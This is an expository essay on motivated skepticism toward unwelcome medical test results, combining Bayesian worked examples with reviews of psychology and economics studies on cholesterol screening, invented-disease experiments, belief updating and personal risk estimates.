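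*Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) uses signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgments, to measure separately how well people tell true claims from false ones, how readily they accept claims in general, and how much more readily they accept claims that suit their own side. Someone could be unusually good at spotting false claims and still favour their own side. An experimenter could apply the same method to medical results by giving people many welcome and unwelcome results, some correct and some not, and counting which ones they accept. A single accuracy rating for one saliva test cannot show whether people given bad news are better at detecting a faulty test or just require stronger evidence before they accept the result.

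## Could the extra doubt be reasonable?

Much of the extra doubt could be reasonable. A bad result surprises people who feel well, and a surprising claim needs stronger evidence than an ordinary one. A student who has felt healthy for twenty years already has evidence about her health, and the result of a paper strip test may not outweigh it. Even Jettinghoff, who argues against explaining motivated reasoning as rational in this way, concedes that wishful doubt and rational doubt are hard to tell apart.

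### How much doubt does a surprising result deserve?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, gives a figure. Suppose that Ben's kidney test has a sensitivity and a specificity of 95%, and that 5% of people like him have early kidney disease. Out of 2,000 such people, 100 are ill, and 95 of them test positive. The other 1,900 are well, but 5% of them also test positive, which adds another 95. The probability that someone with a positive result is ill is the share of true positives among all positives:

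(0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.5

A positive result is right 50% of the time. Of the 1,810 people who test negative, 1,805 are well, so a negative result is right 99.7% of the time. Anna could rate her result as about twice as likely to be correct as Ben rates his, and both would be right.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. An ill person is 19 times as likely as a well person to test positive (95% against 5%), so a positive result multiplies the odds of illness by 19. Ben starts at 1 to 19 and moves to 1 to 1. If he takes a second test whose errors are independent of the first one's, a positive result moves him to 19 to 1, or 95%, and a negative result returns him to 1 to 19, or 5%. Either way he learns a lot. Anna's negative result has already lowered her odds of illness to 1 to 361, and a positive result on a second test would only return her to the 5% she started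 with. An impartial adviser would therefore recommend a second test to Ben but not to Anna.

A second positive result is stronger evidence if the two tests' errors are independent. If hard exercise caused Ben's first abnormal reading and he goes to the gym again the night before the second test, another positive adds little. If the two tests always made the same mistakes, it would add nothing, and his chance of having the condition would still be 50%.

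When half the people tested are ill, positive and negative results are both right 95% of the time. Ben then has no reason to trust his result less than Anna trusts hers, so any gap between their ratings must have another explanation.

Asking people how good the test is in general doesn't avoid the problem, because a surprising result is also evidence about the test. Suppose a student thinks the saliva test is equally likely to be 95% accurate or worthless, no better than a coin toss, and that she has a 5% chance of having the deficiency. She should expect a positive result 9.5% of the time from an accurate test and 50% of the time from a worthless one. A positive result should therefore lower her confidence that the test is accurate from 50% to 16%, and a negative result should raise it to 64%. If she had thought she had a 50% chance of having the deficiency, neither result would have changed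 her opinion of the test.

Expectation could even produce the pattern in the 1998 reliability study, where the test's false positive rate mattered mainly to people with bad news. Suppose people assume they are healthy, so that they give themselves a 95% chance of having TAA if they hear that it is good for them and a 5% chance if they hear that it is bad. If the test never misses TAA, the probability that a positive result is correct works out as follows:

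| | 10% false positive rate | 0.05% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| TAA is good for health | 99.5% | almost 100% |
| TAA is bad for health | 34% | 99% |

On these assumptions, people with good news were right to ignore the false positive rate, because it made almost no difference to them. The study is still good evidence against blanket denial, but its evidence that people examine good news carelessly is weaker than it first seems.

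### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the matter

Watching when people stop does not solve the problem either. In the earlier threshold example, Ben started at even odds and needed a lead of one clue to accept that he was well, but a lead of three to accept that he was ill. Each clue was right 75% of the time, so it multiplied the odds by three.

Clara starts out thinking she is three times as likely to be well as ill. She is even-handed and accepts either conclusion once she is 90% sure of it, at odds of 9 to 1. One clue for health triples her starting odds to 9 to 1, and she stops. To conclude that she is ill, she needs one clue to reach even odds and two more to reach 9 to 1 the other way. She stops exactly where Ben does.

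David is more confident than Clara of being healthy, putting the odds at 9 to 1, but he is a worrier and needs less evidence to believe he is ill than to believe he is healthy. He also stops in the same places.

| | Prior odds of being well | Certainty needed to accept health | Certainty needed to accept illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 1 to 1 | 75% | 96% |
| Clara | 3 to 1 | 90% | 90% |
| David | 9 to 1 | 96% | 75% |

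An observer who sees only how long people keep looking cannot tell whether they are biased towards good news, biased towards bad news, or unbiased. More observations of the same kind wouldn't help, nor would stronger or weaker clues. How long a person looks depends on the distance between their starting and stopping points, and different starting points can give the same distance.

Clara's lopsided stopping rule is also a good one if her prior is right. When three quarters of people are well, it leads to a wrong conclusion 10% of the time. It is as accurate as waiting for a lead of two clues either way, and it takes about one fewer clue on average. So in a mostly healthy population, someone who accepts good news quickly and bad news slowly can just be saving effort.

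To tell the three apart, a researcher has to know the prior. She could ask them beforehand how likely they are to be ill, or set the prior herself by telling them that half of the people like them have the disease. If they believed her, Clara would wait for a lead of two clues in either direction, David would want a lead of three for health but only one for illness, and Ben would go on as before.

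### Arguments that contradict a belief

Prior beliefs make people examine evidence longer, even when the evidence has nothing to do with their health. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, gave 54 students two short arguments on each of seven issues, one for each side. For example, the argument for abolishing the death penalty was that courts might sentence innocent people to death, and the argument against was that an executed murderer can never commit another crime. The students, who had stated their own opinions four to six weeks earlier, judged how well each conclusion followed from its premise. The instructions stressed that this was different from agreeing with the conclusion.

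On five of the seven issues, students rated arguments against their own opinion as much weaker, often about half as strong, and took longer to read them. When they listed their thoughts about a conclusion they disagreed with, most were objections. The other two issues, executing murderers under 16 and random alcohol checks on drivers, were ones the students knew and cared relatively little about.

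These signs look very much like those in the saliva experiments, a comparison Edwards and Smith make themselves. They report that Ditto and Lopez's students who got bad news waited about 30 seconds longer for a test that supposedly took between ten seconds and two minutes. They also point out that the saliva test threatened something students wanted for themselves, whereas the arguments threatened opinions students had held for some time.

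But people can want their opinions to be true, so in a second experiment Edwards and Smith looked at how strongly people felt. They gave 85 students with similar knowledge of the death penalty a single argument against it. Among students who disagreed with the argument, those with strong feelings rated it as weaker and listed more objections than those without, although their opinions were no more extreme. This suggests that feelings affect how people judge an argument, beyond the effect of their beliefs. It doesn't prove it, because the experimenters could not assign feelings at random, and people with strong feelings may differ in other ways.

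Edwards and Smith think the extra scrutiny can be rational. Looking for a flaw takes effort, and the search is more likely to find one when the conclusion is improbable. A psychologist whose experiment fails to show a well-established effect will search for what went wrong, but if the results come out as predicted, she will usually accept them.

They also see two limits to this defence. The scrutiny is only as reasonable as the belief behind it, and people do not always form their opinions on abortion or gay rights by weighing evidence. The students with strong feelings also tended to repeat the same objection in different words, which gave them no further reason for doubt. The first limit applies to health as well. Ben may expect to be well because he has no symptoms and no family history, or because he finds the alternative unpleasant to think about. In the second case, his doubt follows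 correctly from his expectation, but the expectation is based on wishful thinking.

### The same result for oneself and for other people

In *Spontaneous Skepticism* (2003), Ditto and four colleagues ran three studies that tried to separate wish from expectation in people's responses to favourable and unfavourable diagnoses. The question was still disputed in 2019, when Mendonça, Mata and Vohs, in *Self-Other Asymmetries in the Perceived Validity of the Implicit Association Test*, tried to settle it with a test of prejudice.

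The Implicit Association Test measures how fast people sort words or pictures into categories. If someone sorts faster when Black names share a key with unpleasant words than with pleasant ones, researchers take this as a sign of an unconscious preference for white people. Mendonça and colleagues had people take the test and then gave them an invented result, described either as their own or as what the test usually shows about other people. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how well the test measures true prejudice.

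In an experiment with 74 people, those told they had strong prejudice rated the test 2.25 on average, while those told that other people had strong prejudice rated it 4.53. When the result was little or no prejudice, the order reversed, with average ratings of 5.40 for people's own results and 3.24 for other people's. Another experiment tested attitudes towards racists, where a negative attitude is the welcome result. People trusted that test more when their result was negative, so they were not just reacting to the word "negative".

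Comparing how people judge their own results with how they judge other people's rules out some explanations for the extra doubt, such as a general distrust of sorting tasks. But people may still doubt their own results because they didn't expect them, since most people think they are less prejudiced than others. In their sixth experiment, Mendonça and colleagues therefore first asked people where they, or others, stood on a nine-point scale, then told them that the test result was two points higher or two points lower than their answer. If people doubt a result only because it differs from what they expected, they should doubt both results equally.

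On a scale from 1 to 9, the 91 people with results about themselves rated the test an average of 5.18 when the result was better than expected and 3.32 when it was worse. People with results about others rated it 4.66 and 4.42, a small difference. This is probably the best evidence in this group of experiments that people's wishes themselves affect their ratings.

It has two weaknesses. First, the welcome results were less surprising on average, because many people had rated themselves too near the top of the scale to get a result two points better. Of the 48 people who got a welcome surprise about themselves, 18 saw a result less than two points from their own estimate, compared with one of the 43 who got an unwelcome surprise. Mendonça and colleagues report that the pattern held when they left such people out. Second, two results can be equally far from someone's best guess without being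 equally surprising, which is harder to fix by leaving people out. A person who calls her attitude "moderately positive" may find "extremely positive" quite believable and "neither positive nor negative" absurd.

### Experiments with known probabilities

Economists have tried to remove this uncertainty by asking people for probabilities, giving them evidence of known strength, and comparing their new probabilities with the ones that Bayes' rule gives. Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, did this with intelligence and beauty. Participants took an intelligence test or had others rate their looks, and estimated their rank in a group of ten. They then learned whether they ranked above or below another member of the group.

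Good and bad news are equally strong evidence in this design. Suppose a woman thinks she is equally likely to hold any of the ten places. If she learns she ranks above a randomly chosen member, her chance of being first should rise from 10% to 20%, and she can rule out being last. If she learns she ranks below, the same figures apply with first and last swapped.

In Eil and Rao's study, people's estimates stayed fairly close to Bayes' rule after good news. After bad news, people gave too little weight to the strength of the evidence, changed their estimates much less predictably, and became reluctant to learn more. In a neutral version of the task, the direction of the news made no difference. Eil and Rao separately varied whether the news was good and whether it agreed with what the person already believed, so their result is harder to explain by expectation than the saliva results.

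Markus Möbius and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with an intelligence quiz. Participants estimated the probability that they had scored in the top half, then received hints that were right 75% of the time, like Ben's clues. Someone who starts at 50% should move up to 75% after a good hint and down to 25% after a bad one. On average, people moved too little in both directions, especially after bad hints. The bias was much weaker in a version that had nothing to do with their own ability.

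Other experimenters have not found this. Coutts (2019), in *Good News and Bad News Are Still News*, compared news about people's abilities, news about money and neutral news. People departed from Bayes' rule in much the same way in all three cases. Wishful thinking can't explain a departure that also appears with neutral news, so an experiment without a neutral comparison could easily mistake an ordinary error for a motivated one. In a 2011 study, Seda Ertac even found the opposite bias, with people giving too much weight to bad news about their own performance.

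The kind of news may explain part of the disagreement. Barron, in *Belief updating*, looked for the same bias in purely financial news and did not find it, although people presumably like gaining money. *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020) deals with news about the world, such as falling death rates from childhood cancer. People feel better if such news is true, but as the title implies, that was not enough to make them trust it more. The bias may arise only when news reflects on the person who receives it. A kidney disease threatens Ben personally, but it reflects little on his intelligence or attractiveness, so it isn't obvious which of these experiments his case resembles most.

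Experiments on beliefs about future misfortunes are closer to medicine. People estimate their own risk of something like cancer, learn how common it is and estimate their risk again. They usually change their estimates more when the misfortune is rarer than they thought. But this comparison can mislead, because a perfectly rational person also changes her estimate by different amounts after good and bad news.

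Suppose Ben thinks that 20% of people get kidney disease but that his own risk is only 10%, because he lives healthily. The average person's odds are then 1 to 4 and his are 1 to 9, so he assumes that his healthy habits multiply the odds by 4/9. If he learns that the average risk is really 30%, he should apply the same 4/9 and raise his estimate of his own risk to 16%. If he learns that it is 10%, he should lower his estimate to 4.7%. He was wrong about the average by ten points in both cases, but his estimate should move six points after the bad news and just over five after the good news. With some other starting figures, the good news should move it more.

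Kuzmanovic and Rigoux (2017), in *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating*, compared changes in people's risk estimates with a rational benchmark of this kind. For each of 80 misfortunes, such as cancer and car theft, 27 participants estimated the average risk and their own. The experimenters then showed them an "actual" risk. Because they had invented these figures, they could choose at random which misfortunes brought good news and keep the surprises nearly equal in size.

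On average, participants changed their estimates of their own risk by 7.5 percentage points after good news and 6.5 after bad news, and their changes after bad news were further from the rational ones. This supports a real bias, but a difference of about one point in a sample of 27 is modest. Kuzmanovic and Rigoux also found that people took 3.2 seconds to give their second estimate after both kinds of news. So people can give bad news less weight without examining it longer, at least when the news is a single number that offers little to examine.

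Even before receiving any news, participants estimated their own risk at six or seven points below the average person's. Some may have had good reasons, but a whole group is unlikely to be safer than average from 80 different misfortunes. If the wish to be safe had already shaped these first estimates, a researcher who treats them as the prior and looks only at what happens afterwards will count some of the wishful thinking as rational.

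### Unequal costs of being wrong

People also have good reasons to check a result apart from how probable it is. If Ben accepts a false positive, he may take drugs he doesn't need, and if he rejects a true one, his disease may get worse untreated. A second blood test is a small burden compared with either mistake.

Suppose needless treatment would do Ben 10 units of harm, untreated disease 30 and another test 1. After his first positive, he has a 50% chance of being ill. If he starts treatment at once, his expected harm is 5. If he retests and follows the second result, there is only a 5% chance that it misleads him. His expected harm from a mistake falls to 1, and the test adds 1, so retesting is clearly better, with a total of 2. Anna has less than a 0.3% chance of being ill, so her expected harm from doing nothing is under 0.1, and a second test would do her more harm than it could prevent.

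The consequences of a mistake do not always justify extra doubt. If treatment is a change of diet and the untreated disease is deadly, Ben should act on the first positive result, and perhaps even on a much weaker suspicion.

The consequences of a result are a reason to retest or wait, but not to think the result is less likely to be correct. Ben can sensibly say, "This is probably right, but I want to be sure before they operate." If he says the test is probably wrong *because* an operation would be dreadful, he is reasoning from what he wants.

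### Which measures survive?

Retesting is the weakest evidence of motivated skepticism, because it can be reasonable if illness was unlikely beforehand or if one kind of error would do more harm than the other. Waiting longer for a strip to change colour is only slightly stronger evidence, because an unbiased person who expects to be healthy will also wait longer. Citing bad nights and skipped meals has the same weakness, since an improbable result probably has a cause other than illness and it is sensible to look for one.

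Accuracy ratings are stronger evidence against the argument that the consequences of a mistake justify the extra doubt, since those consequences should not affect the ratings. But the ratings in the saliva experiments remain ambiguous unless the researcher also knows what result the students expected.

The strongest evidence comes from experiments that measured or controlled expectations: the sixth experiment on the prejudice test, the work on intelligence and beauty, and the study of future misfortunes. The puzzle about monks who die young is also fairly strong evidence, because students had little reason to expect any particular answer. Together, these studies make it likely that wishes add some doubt of their own. They don't show that wishes caused most of the doubt in the saliva experiments. The studies that found no bias with money or with news about the world also suggest that the effect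 is not universal.

A better saliva experiment would be fairly easy to design. The researcher could tell students that half of all people have the deficiency, ask each student before the test how likely she thinks she is to have it, and then compare only those who answered about 50%. If the students know the test is 95% accurate, those with good news and those with bad news should both put the chance that their result is correct at about 95%. If those with bad news said 70%, surprise could not explain their extra doubt.

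## Does the same thing happen with real screening results?

People sometimes doubt bad results from real screenings, but mostly when the news surprises them. In a cholesterol screening in Berlin, people who had expected a high reading and got one trusted the test about as much as people with good readings did. Researchers have also found many people who don't fully believe good news.

Researchers can follow up with people six months after a real screening result and ask whether they have acted on it. They can't do this with a sham result, because participants are told soon afterward that the disease was invented. But researchers can't assign real results at random, so people with bad results may differ from the rest in other ways. Asking people beforehand what result they expect solves part of this problem, because researchers can then separate the effect of bad news from the effect of surprising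 news.

### Cholesterol readings in Berlin

Renner invited people to two cholesterol tests, six months apart. Before each test, they rated the level they expected from 1 (very low) to 7 (very high), where 4 meant optimal. An assistant then took blood from a fingertip, measured the cholesterol and told them the exact reading. A reading of 200 milligrams per decilitre or less was good news. People with higher readings also heard about the risk of heart disease.

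Everyone then answered two questions. How likely was the result to be wrong, and how likely was it to be a temporary fluctuation? Renner averaged the answers into a score for perceived accuracy from 1 to 7, where a higher score means more trust. At the second visit, before the new reading, she also asked people whether they had cut down on cholesterol, calories or fat since the first. These are the figures for the 590 people who completed both visits:

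| Expected at first test | Result of first test | People | Perceived accuracy | Reported a healthier diet later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 99 | 6.0 | 24% |
| Good | Bad | 128 | 5.2 | 43% |
| Bad | Bad | 285 | 5.9 | 54% |
| Bad | Good | 78 | 5.8 | 28% |

Only people who got unexpected bad news trusted the test clearly less. The other differences in perceived accuracy were small enough to be due to chance. Even a score of 5.2 is well above the middle of the scale, so the typical doubter thought the result was probably right.

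Doubting a surprising result can be reasonable, as the Bayesian calculation for Ben's kidney test showed, but only if the expectation it contradicts is reasonable too. Of the 227 people in Berlin who expected a good reading, 128 (56%) got a bad one, whereas only 78 (21%) of the 363 who expected a bad reading were wrong. The optimists may have reasoned sensibly from what they believed about their health, but most of them were mistaken about it.

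### Was it the bad news or the surprise?

Renner argues that earlier experiments may not have separated the effect of bad news from the effect of unexpected news, since healthy students seldom expect to hear that something is wrong with them. She could separate the two because high cholesterol is so common that 61% of her participants expected a bad reading.

Her figures only partly support this argument. If surprise alone caused the doubt, people who got unexpected good news should have doubted it too, yet they gave the test 5.8. At the first test, people seem to have doubted a result only when it was both bad and surprising. But the good and bad news may not have been equally surprising. Someone who rates her expected cholesterol at 5 out of 7 counts as expecting bad news, but she won't be very surprised to hear that it is normal.

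Gamp and Renner (2015), in *Experience-based health risk feedback and lack of reassurance*, went back to the laboratory so that they could assign results at random and also record what people expected. They told 96 people, nearly all students, about an invented stress-related illness called Tucson fatigue syndrome and asked how high they expected their own risk to be. The participants then watched their heart signals on a screen while they rested, gave a five-minute speech on camera and rested again. Afterwards the computer told them, at random, that their risk was clearly increased or clearly reduced.

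People with bad news accepted their result less than people with good news, averaging 3.37 versus 4.52 on a scale from 1 to 6. Among people with good news, those who had expected a high risk were less willing to believe that theirs was low. Among people with bad news, the effect of expectation was too weak to distinguish clearly from chance. Bad news still reduced trust on average when the researchers took expectation into account, which counts against the idea that surprise fully explains the earlier experiments.

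This experiment may have exaggerated the effect of bad news. Participants who were told their stress reading was bad had just given a speech to a camera, so they had a very good reason to suspect a temporary fluctuation. Participants with good readings had no such reason to doubt them. Part of the gap between the two groups may therefore reflect sensible doubt about the method.

### The second cholesterol test

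Renner used the second test in Berlin to find out who was examining the results closely. She assumed that people who think carefully about a result will trust it more if it agrees with an earlier one. On the quantity-of-processing view, agreement should matter to people with bad news but not to people with good news, who accept it without much thought. In her own theory, the cue-adaptive reasoning account, Renner adds that surprising news also makes people think harder, even if it is good. Only people who expect good news and get it should then overlook a contradiction between the two tests.

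The 479 people whose readings both fell on the same side of 200 trusted the second result, whether it was good or bad and whether or not they had expected it. The other 111 got one good result and one bad. When the second result was the bad one, they rated it 4.9 on average, compared with 5.8 among people who got bad news twice. People who got unexpected good news after a bad first result doubted it about as much. People who had expected the good news trusted it regardless of the earlier reading, as Renner's account predicts.

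The distortion account does not easily explain how people reacted when they had hoped for better and got a second bad result. They had strong motives to reject it, since it was unwelcome and unexpected, yet they trusted it about as much as other people trusted expected good news. Going by these figures, Ben will probably believe his second clinic if it also finds signs of kidney disease.

Some of the doubt about contradictory results was justified. Suppose a woman's cholesterol is 196 in spring and 204 in autumn. Both readings may be accurate, but the first counts as good news and the second as bad because they fall on opposite sides of a cutoff. She would be right to say that the second could be a temporary fluctuation. People close to the cutoff are the most likely to cross it between tests, and a "good" or "bad" result means least for them.

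The people who accepted contradictory good news might also have had a sensible reason. Someone who gets a high reading, changes her diet for six months and then gets a low one can reasonably believe both results. Renner checked this and found that reported changes in diet made no difference to how accurate people thought the second result was. But her questions about diet were yes-or-no, so they could not distinguish someone who had only given up butter from someone who had changed her whole diet.

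One comparison comes close to isolating the effect of bad news. It involves people whose second result contradicted the first but was the one they expected. They trusted the second result if it was good and doubted it if it was bad. Surprise cannot explain this difference, because they all expected the result they got. But the comparison includes very few people. Judging from Renner's totals, 76 people moved from a bad result to a good one and only 35 moved the other way. Most people whose first result was good expected another good one, so only some of those 35 can have expected the bad result.

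Renner also used people's ratings to infer how hard they were thinking. She did not time them or ask what they were thinking about, and she says that her account still needs direct evidence.

### Believing the number but not the danger

In 1993, Robert Croyle, Yi-Chun Sun and Douglas Louie published research on how college students and other local residents reacted to cholesterol results. According to Renner, their experiment showed a pattern similar to the one in the TAA experiments. Croyle and his colleagues also distinguished between doubting a result and playing down the condition.

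In Renner's Berlin study, people's trust in a bad result after the second test depended on whether it agreed with the first, and what they had expected made no clear difference. But unexpected bad news still worried people less than expected bad news did, even when both tests agreed. One explanation is that people who can no longer dispute the number dispute its importance instead. Renner considers this but is not convinced, because people who got contradictory good news felt more threatened if they had expected bad news, which is the opposite of playing a danger down.

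Another, simpler explanation for the difference in worry is that people who expect a good reading may have fewer other risk factors. A slim non-smoker whose parents lived to ninety has less reason to worry about high cholesterol than someone with the same reading whose father had a heart attack at fifty.

Many people acted on a bad result despite their doubts. Half of those whose first result was bad reported a healthier diet six months later, compared with 26% of those whose first result was good. Even among people whose bad result was unexpected, the group that trusted the test least, 43% did. Someone who thinks a result is only probably right can still decide to eat less fat, which has little downside and may help either way.

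These figures are self-reported, and people who have just been warned about heart disease may feel some pressure to say they have done something about it. About 70% of the people who got unexpected bad news at the first test again expected good news at the second. Stubbornness may not fully explain this, because 42% of them said they had changed their behaviour in the meantime, and some may have reasonably expected their cholesterol to fall.

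Another concern is that the most sceptical people may have skipped the second test. Renner recruited 1,487 people for the first test, and fewer than half came back. Those who dropped out were younger and had lower cholesterol on average, but they had trusted the first result as much as those who returned, so it seems unlikely that she lost mainly the doubters. However, everyone in the study had volunteered for a test, and people who would refuse to believe any bad news may not volunteer.

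### When good news does not reassure

In several studies, unexpected good news was not the easiest news to accept, which suggests that people don't simply believe what they want to believe. Renner mentions a 1984 study of chemotherapy patients in which rapid shrinking of a tumour, a better result than patients expect, could cause more distress than gradual shrinking.

In *Lack of reassurance after unexpected positive health risk feedback*, Kollmann, Nussbeck and colleagues (2021) followed 1,055 people in the German city of Konstanz for six months after they received their real cholesterol readings. People who had expected high cholesterol but had a normal level remained more worried about it than people who had expected a normal level. They even seemed more worried than people who had expected a normal level but had a high one. After six months, average worry on a scale from 1 to 7 was 2.86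 for people with unexpected good news and 2.12 for people with unexpected bad news.

Those two averages are uncertain because only 21 people with unexpected good news answered all three questionnaires. Another limitation is that Kollmann and colleagues asked how worried people felt, not whether they believed the result. A woman may accept that her cholesterol is normal today but worry about next year. Even so, people's expectations seem to have had a lasting effect on how they felt about their results, and their wishes cannot easily explain the direction of that effect.

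*Pre-Feedback Risk Expectancies and Reception of Low-Risk Health Feedback* (Gamp and Renner, 2016) again used an invented illness and random results to rule out differences in people's real health. In two online studies, with 187 and 565 participants, people answered 25 questions about stress and estimated their chance of developing the illness within ten years. The researchers then told them that their risk was 28% or 38%, and focused on those told 28%. In the smaller study, people who had expected a higher figure then rated their risk at 4.20 on average, on a scale from 1 to 10, while those who had expected a lower figure rated it at 2.62. In the larger study, the averages were 4.88 and 2.58.

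In the larger study, people also learned the supposed risk of an average person of their age and sex, which was 17%, 28% or 39%. They adjusted their estimate for the average person to fit the figure, so they evidently understood it. Yet those who had expected a high risk for themselves still thought they were in more danger than the average person.

Gamp and Renner see this as a problem for the theory that people accept good news to feel better about themselves, and they are probably right. It does not show that the participants reasoned badly. Suppose a woman thinks her risk is 60%, because she sleeps poorly and has worked two jobs for years, and a short questionnaire estimates it at 28%. Unless she trusts the questionnaire completely, she should settle on a figure between 28% and 60%. A woman who started at 10% and got the same result should likewise settle between 10% and 28%. The two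 women would still disagree, even though both had taken the result into account.

People may also have practical reasons to resist good news. Someone who wrongly believes she is healthy may stop taking precautions, and someone who celebrates early may be disappointed later. Kollmann and colleagues mention both possibilities, and also suggest that people may prefer information that fits their existing view of themselves, even a gloomy one. A person who refuses to relax because she fears disappointment is still letting her feelings influence her beliefs, so doubt about good news can also be motivated.

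### Personal risk estimates

Many screening programmes now give people an estimate of their chance of becoming ill. An estimate is easier to dispute than a laboratory reading because it describes what happens to people with similar characteristics, and everyone knows something about themselves that the calculation left out.

People who doubt these estimates often believe that their risk is higher. Gamp and Renner cite a 2004 study in which 44% of patients believed that their risk of colon cancer was higher than their personal estimate. *Experience-based health risk feedback and lack of reassurance* describes a similar result among healthy relatives of people with Alzheimer's disease, who learned which version of the APOE gene they carried and what it meant for their own risk. Of those who remembered their result correctly, 33% still believed that their risk was higher, perhaps because a single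 gene result did not reassure them after they had seen a parent develop the disease.

*Testing Explanations for Skepticism of Personalized Risk Information* (Waters, Taber and colleagues, 2023) compared four explanations for this kind of disbelief. The researchers recruited 356 people in places such as barbershops and churches and gave them estimates of their risk of diabetes and several other diseases. Then they asked the participants what the diabetes estimate was and what they thought their risk really was. Of the participants, 42% accepted the estimate, 40% thought their risk was higher and 18% thought it was lower.

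Education, skill with numbers and skill with graphs did not predict disbelief, so trouble reading the numbers did not explain it. Surprise was another possible explanation, and people who were more surprised were more likely to think their risk was higher than the estimate. A third was that some people felt the information did not apply to them. Members of marginalized racial and ethnic groups were more likely to think their risk was lower than the estimate.

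The evidence for the remaining explanation, motivated reasoning, was mixed. People with a higher estimated risk, and people who felt worse about the information, were more likely to believe that their true risk was lower than the estimate. But this pattern did not depend on how much people tended to avoid health information or to think about their own strengths when threatened, although both tendencies should matter if people are defending themselves against bad news.

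The link with higher risk is also weak evidence. Someone whose estimate is very high has more room to guess below it than above it, and the opposite is true of someone whose estimate is very low, so careless guessing alone would make people at high risk look like optimists. The link with negative feelings partly avoids this problem, but it doesn't show whether people doubted the estimate because it upset them or were upset because they thought it unfair. Waters and colleagues conclude that disbelief probably has several causes.

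### How people remember their results

Doubt in the first few minutes matters less if people later forget the result. *How well do people recall risk factor test results?* (Croyle, Loftus and colleagues, 2006) reports on 496 adults who were screened for cholesterol, given counselling and interviewed one, three or six months later. Only 38.0% remembered their exact level, but 88.7% remembered their risk category. The people with the worst results were the most likely to remember them as healthier than they were. Age, education, knowledge and efforts to lower cholesterol did not predict this error.

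Croyle and colleagues interpret the errors as a bias towards a flattering view of oneself, but ordinary forgetting could produce some of the same pattern. A man who has forgotten that his cholesterol was 290 will probably guess a more typical number, which will be lower. Someone in the worst risk category can only misremember their category as a better one. If forgetting were the whole explanation, people with unusually low cholesterol should misremember it as higher just as often.

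This memory bias also differs from motivated skepticism as measured in laboratory studies. A person who remembers a result of 290 as 250 may have fully believed it on the day, and is not demanding more evidence. But the practical effect could be similar, since a patient who gradually remembers a bad result as better ends up believing the problem is milder than the test showed.

### What patients say in interviews

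Interviews can show how people reason about a real result, but not how common each reaction is. *They are saying it's high, but I think it's quite low*, an interview study, takes its title from a patient in the heart checks offered by Britain's National Health Service. In the study, a man of 57 was surprised to hear that his "heart age" was high, because he felt energetic, played sport and was never tired. Feeling well is real evidence about some illnesses, but poor evidence about cholesterol or blood pressure, which can be high for years without symptoms.

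*Patient reactions to a web-based cardiovascular risk calculator in type 2 diabetes* reports that patients who felt upset by their estimated risk of heart disease often discounted it. Many also found the information confusing, so it is hard to know how much of the discounting came from distress and how much from not understanding the estimate.

Women have often believed breast cancer screening results that the laboratory experiments suggest they might doubt. *How do women experience a false-positive test result from breast screening?* reviews interviews with women who had an alarming first result and then learned that they did not have cancer. Although they had good reason to doubt the screening, they generally believed their results were accurate. They tended to see the episode as a narrow escape from cancer rather than an example of the limits of screening.

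*How do women experience a change in their clinically-derived breast cancer risk* draws on interviews at a British clinic for women with a family history of the disease. The clinic had discharged some of them and later told them that their estimated risk had risen. These women accepted the news without much apparent concern and did not blame the clinic for discharging them. The higher estimate entitled them to yearly mammograms, and they were delighted to be back under the clinic's care.

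## What makes people readier to accept an unwelcome result?

Better evidence has the clearest effect. People who got bad news from the saliva test trusted it more when its false positive rate was very low, and people in Berlin trusted a bad cholesterol reading more when it agreed with an earlier one. Psychologists have also tried to make the news less threatening by mentioning a treatment, by letting people hear someone else treat the problem as minor, or by first having them think about something they value. These measures can reduce worry or change what people plan to do, but there is much less evidence that they make people believe a result about themselves.

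### Does it help to know that there is a treatment?

The British women whose estimated breast cancer risk had risen may have taken the news calmly because the higher estimate entitled them to yearly mammograms. People who can do something about a disease have less reason to hope the test is wrong.

In 1988, Ditto, Jemmott and John Darley tested whether the prospect of treatment makes people readier to accept a bad result by telling some students who took the TAA test that the deficiency was treatable. Kunda reports that students doubted a bad result as usual, but she doesn't compare those who heard about a treatment with those who didn't, so her summary doesn't show how much a treatment reduces the doubt.

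That comparison would be useful because treatability should affect the two ratings differently. A treatable condition is less serious, so a student who hears about a treatment and then calls the deficiency mild may be reasoning well. But whether a treatment exists has almost no bearing on whether a strip of paper can detect the deficiency. If hearing about a treatment made students with bad news trust the test more, surprise could not easily explain the change, since both groups would have been equally confident of being healthy beforehand.

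A later experiment by Erica Dawson and her colleagues measured what people did rather than what they believed. The researchers told people that they were at risk of alopecia areata, which can cause hair loss but is otherwise harmless. According to HealthDay's *People Shun Help for Illnesses They View as 'Untreatable'*, one group heard that the condition was severe and untreatable, and the other that it was treatable. People in the first group were less likely to ask for a conclusive genetic test or to volunteer for a future study of the disease. They had also been told that the condition was severe, so the lack of a treatment may not fully explain the difference.

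Ditto and Lopez took retesting as a sign of doubt. By that measure, people who thought alopecia was treatable would count as more doubtful, though they may just have been more willing to find out whether they had it.

Refusing the genetic test could also be sensible. A second kidney test was worth the trouble for Ben because whether he started treatment depended on the result. If there were no treatment, he would have little reason to take the test unless he needed the result to plan his life.

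### The influence of another patient

Patients often hear about other people's results, in a waiting room or from relatives. Croyle and Hunt (1991), in *Coping With Health Threat*, studied this with students who all tested positive for an enzyme deficiency that supposedly raised the risk of pancreatic disorders. Each student took the test alongside an experimenters' assistant who posed as another participant. The assistant tested positive in some sessions and negative in others, and in half the sessions also made a remark that played down the deficiency.

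The remark made students less concerned about their result, but what they intended to do about it depended instead on whether the confederate had tested positive. The confederate's result seems to have affected their intentions by changing how common they thought the deficiency was, which had also influenced how serious it seemed in the 1986 experiment. Students who saw another positive result presumably thought the deficiency was common and so needed less action.

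The remark shows how easily someone can calm a patient without giving her any evidence. The confederate had no special knowledge of the pancreas, so students had little reason to feel reassured. The remark did not determine their plans, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to comfort a patient without putting her off treatment. However, this was one laboratory experiment with an invented condition.

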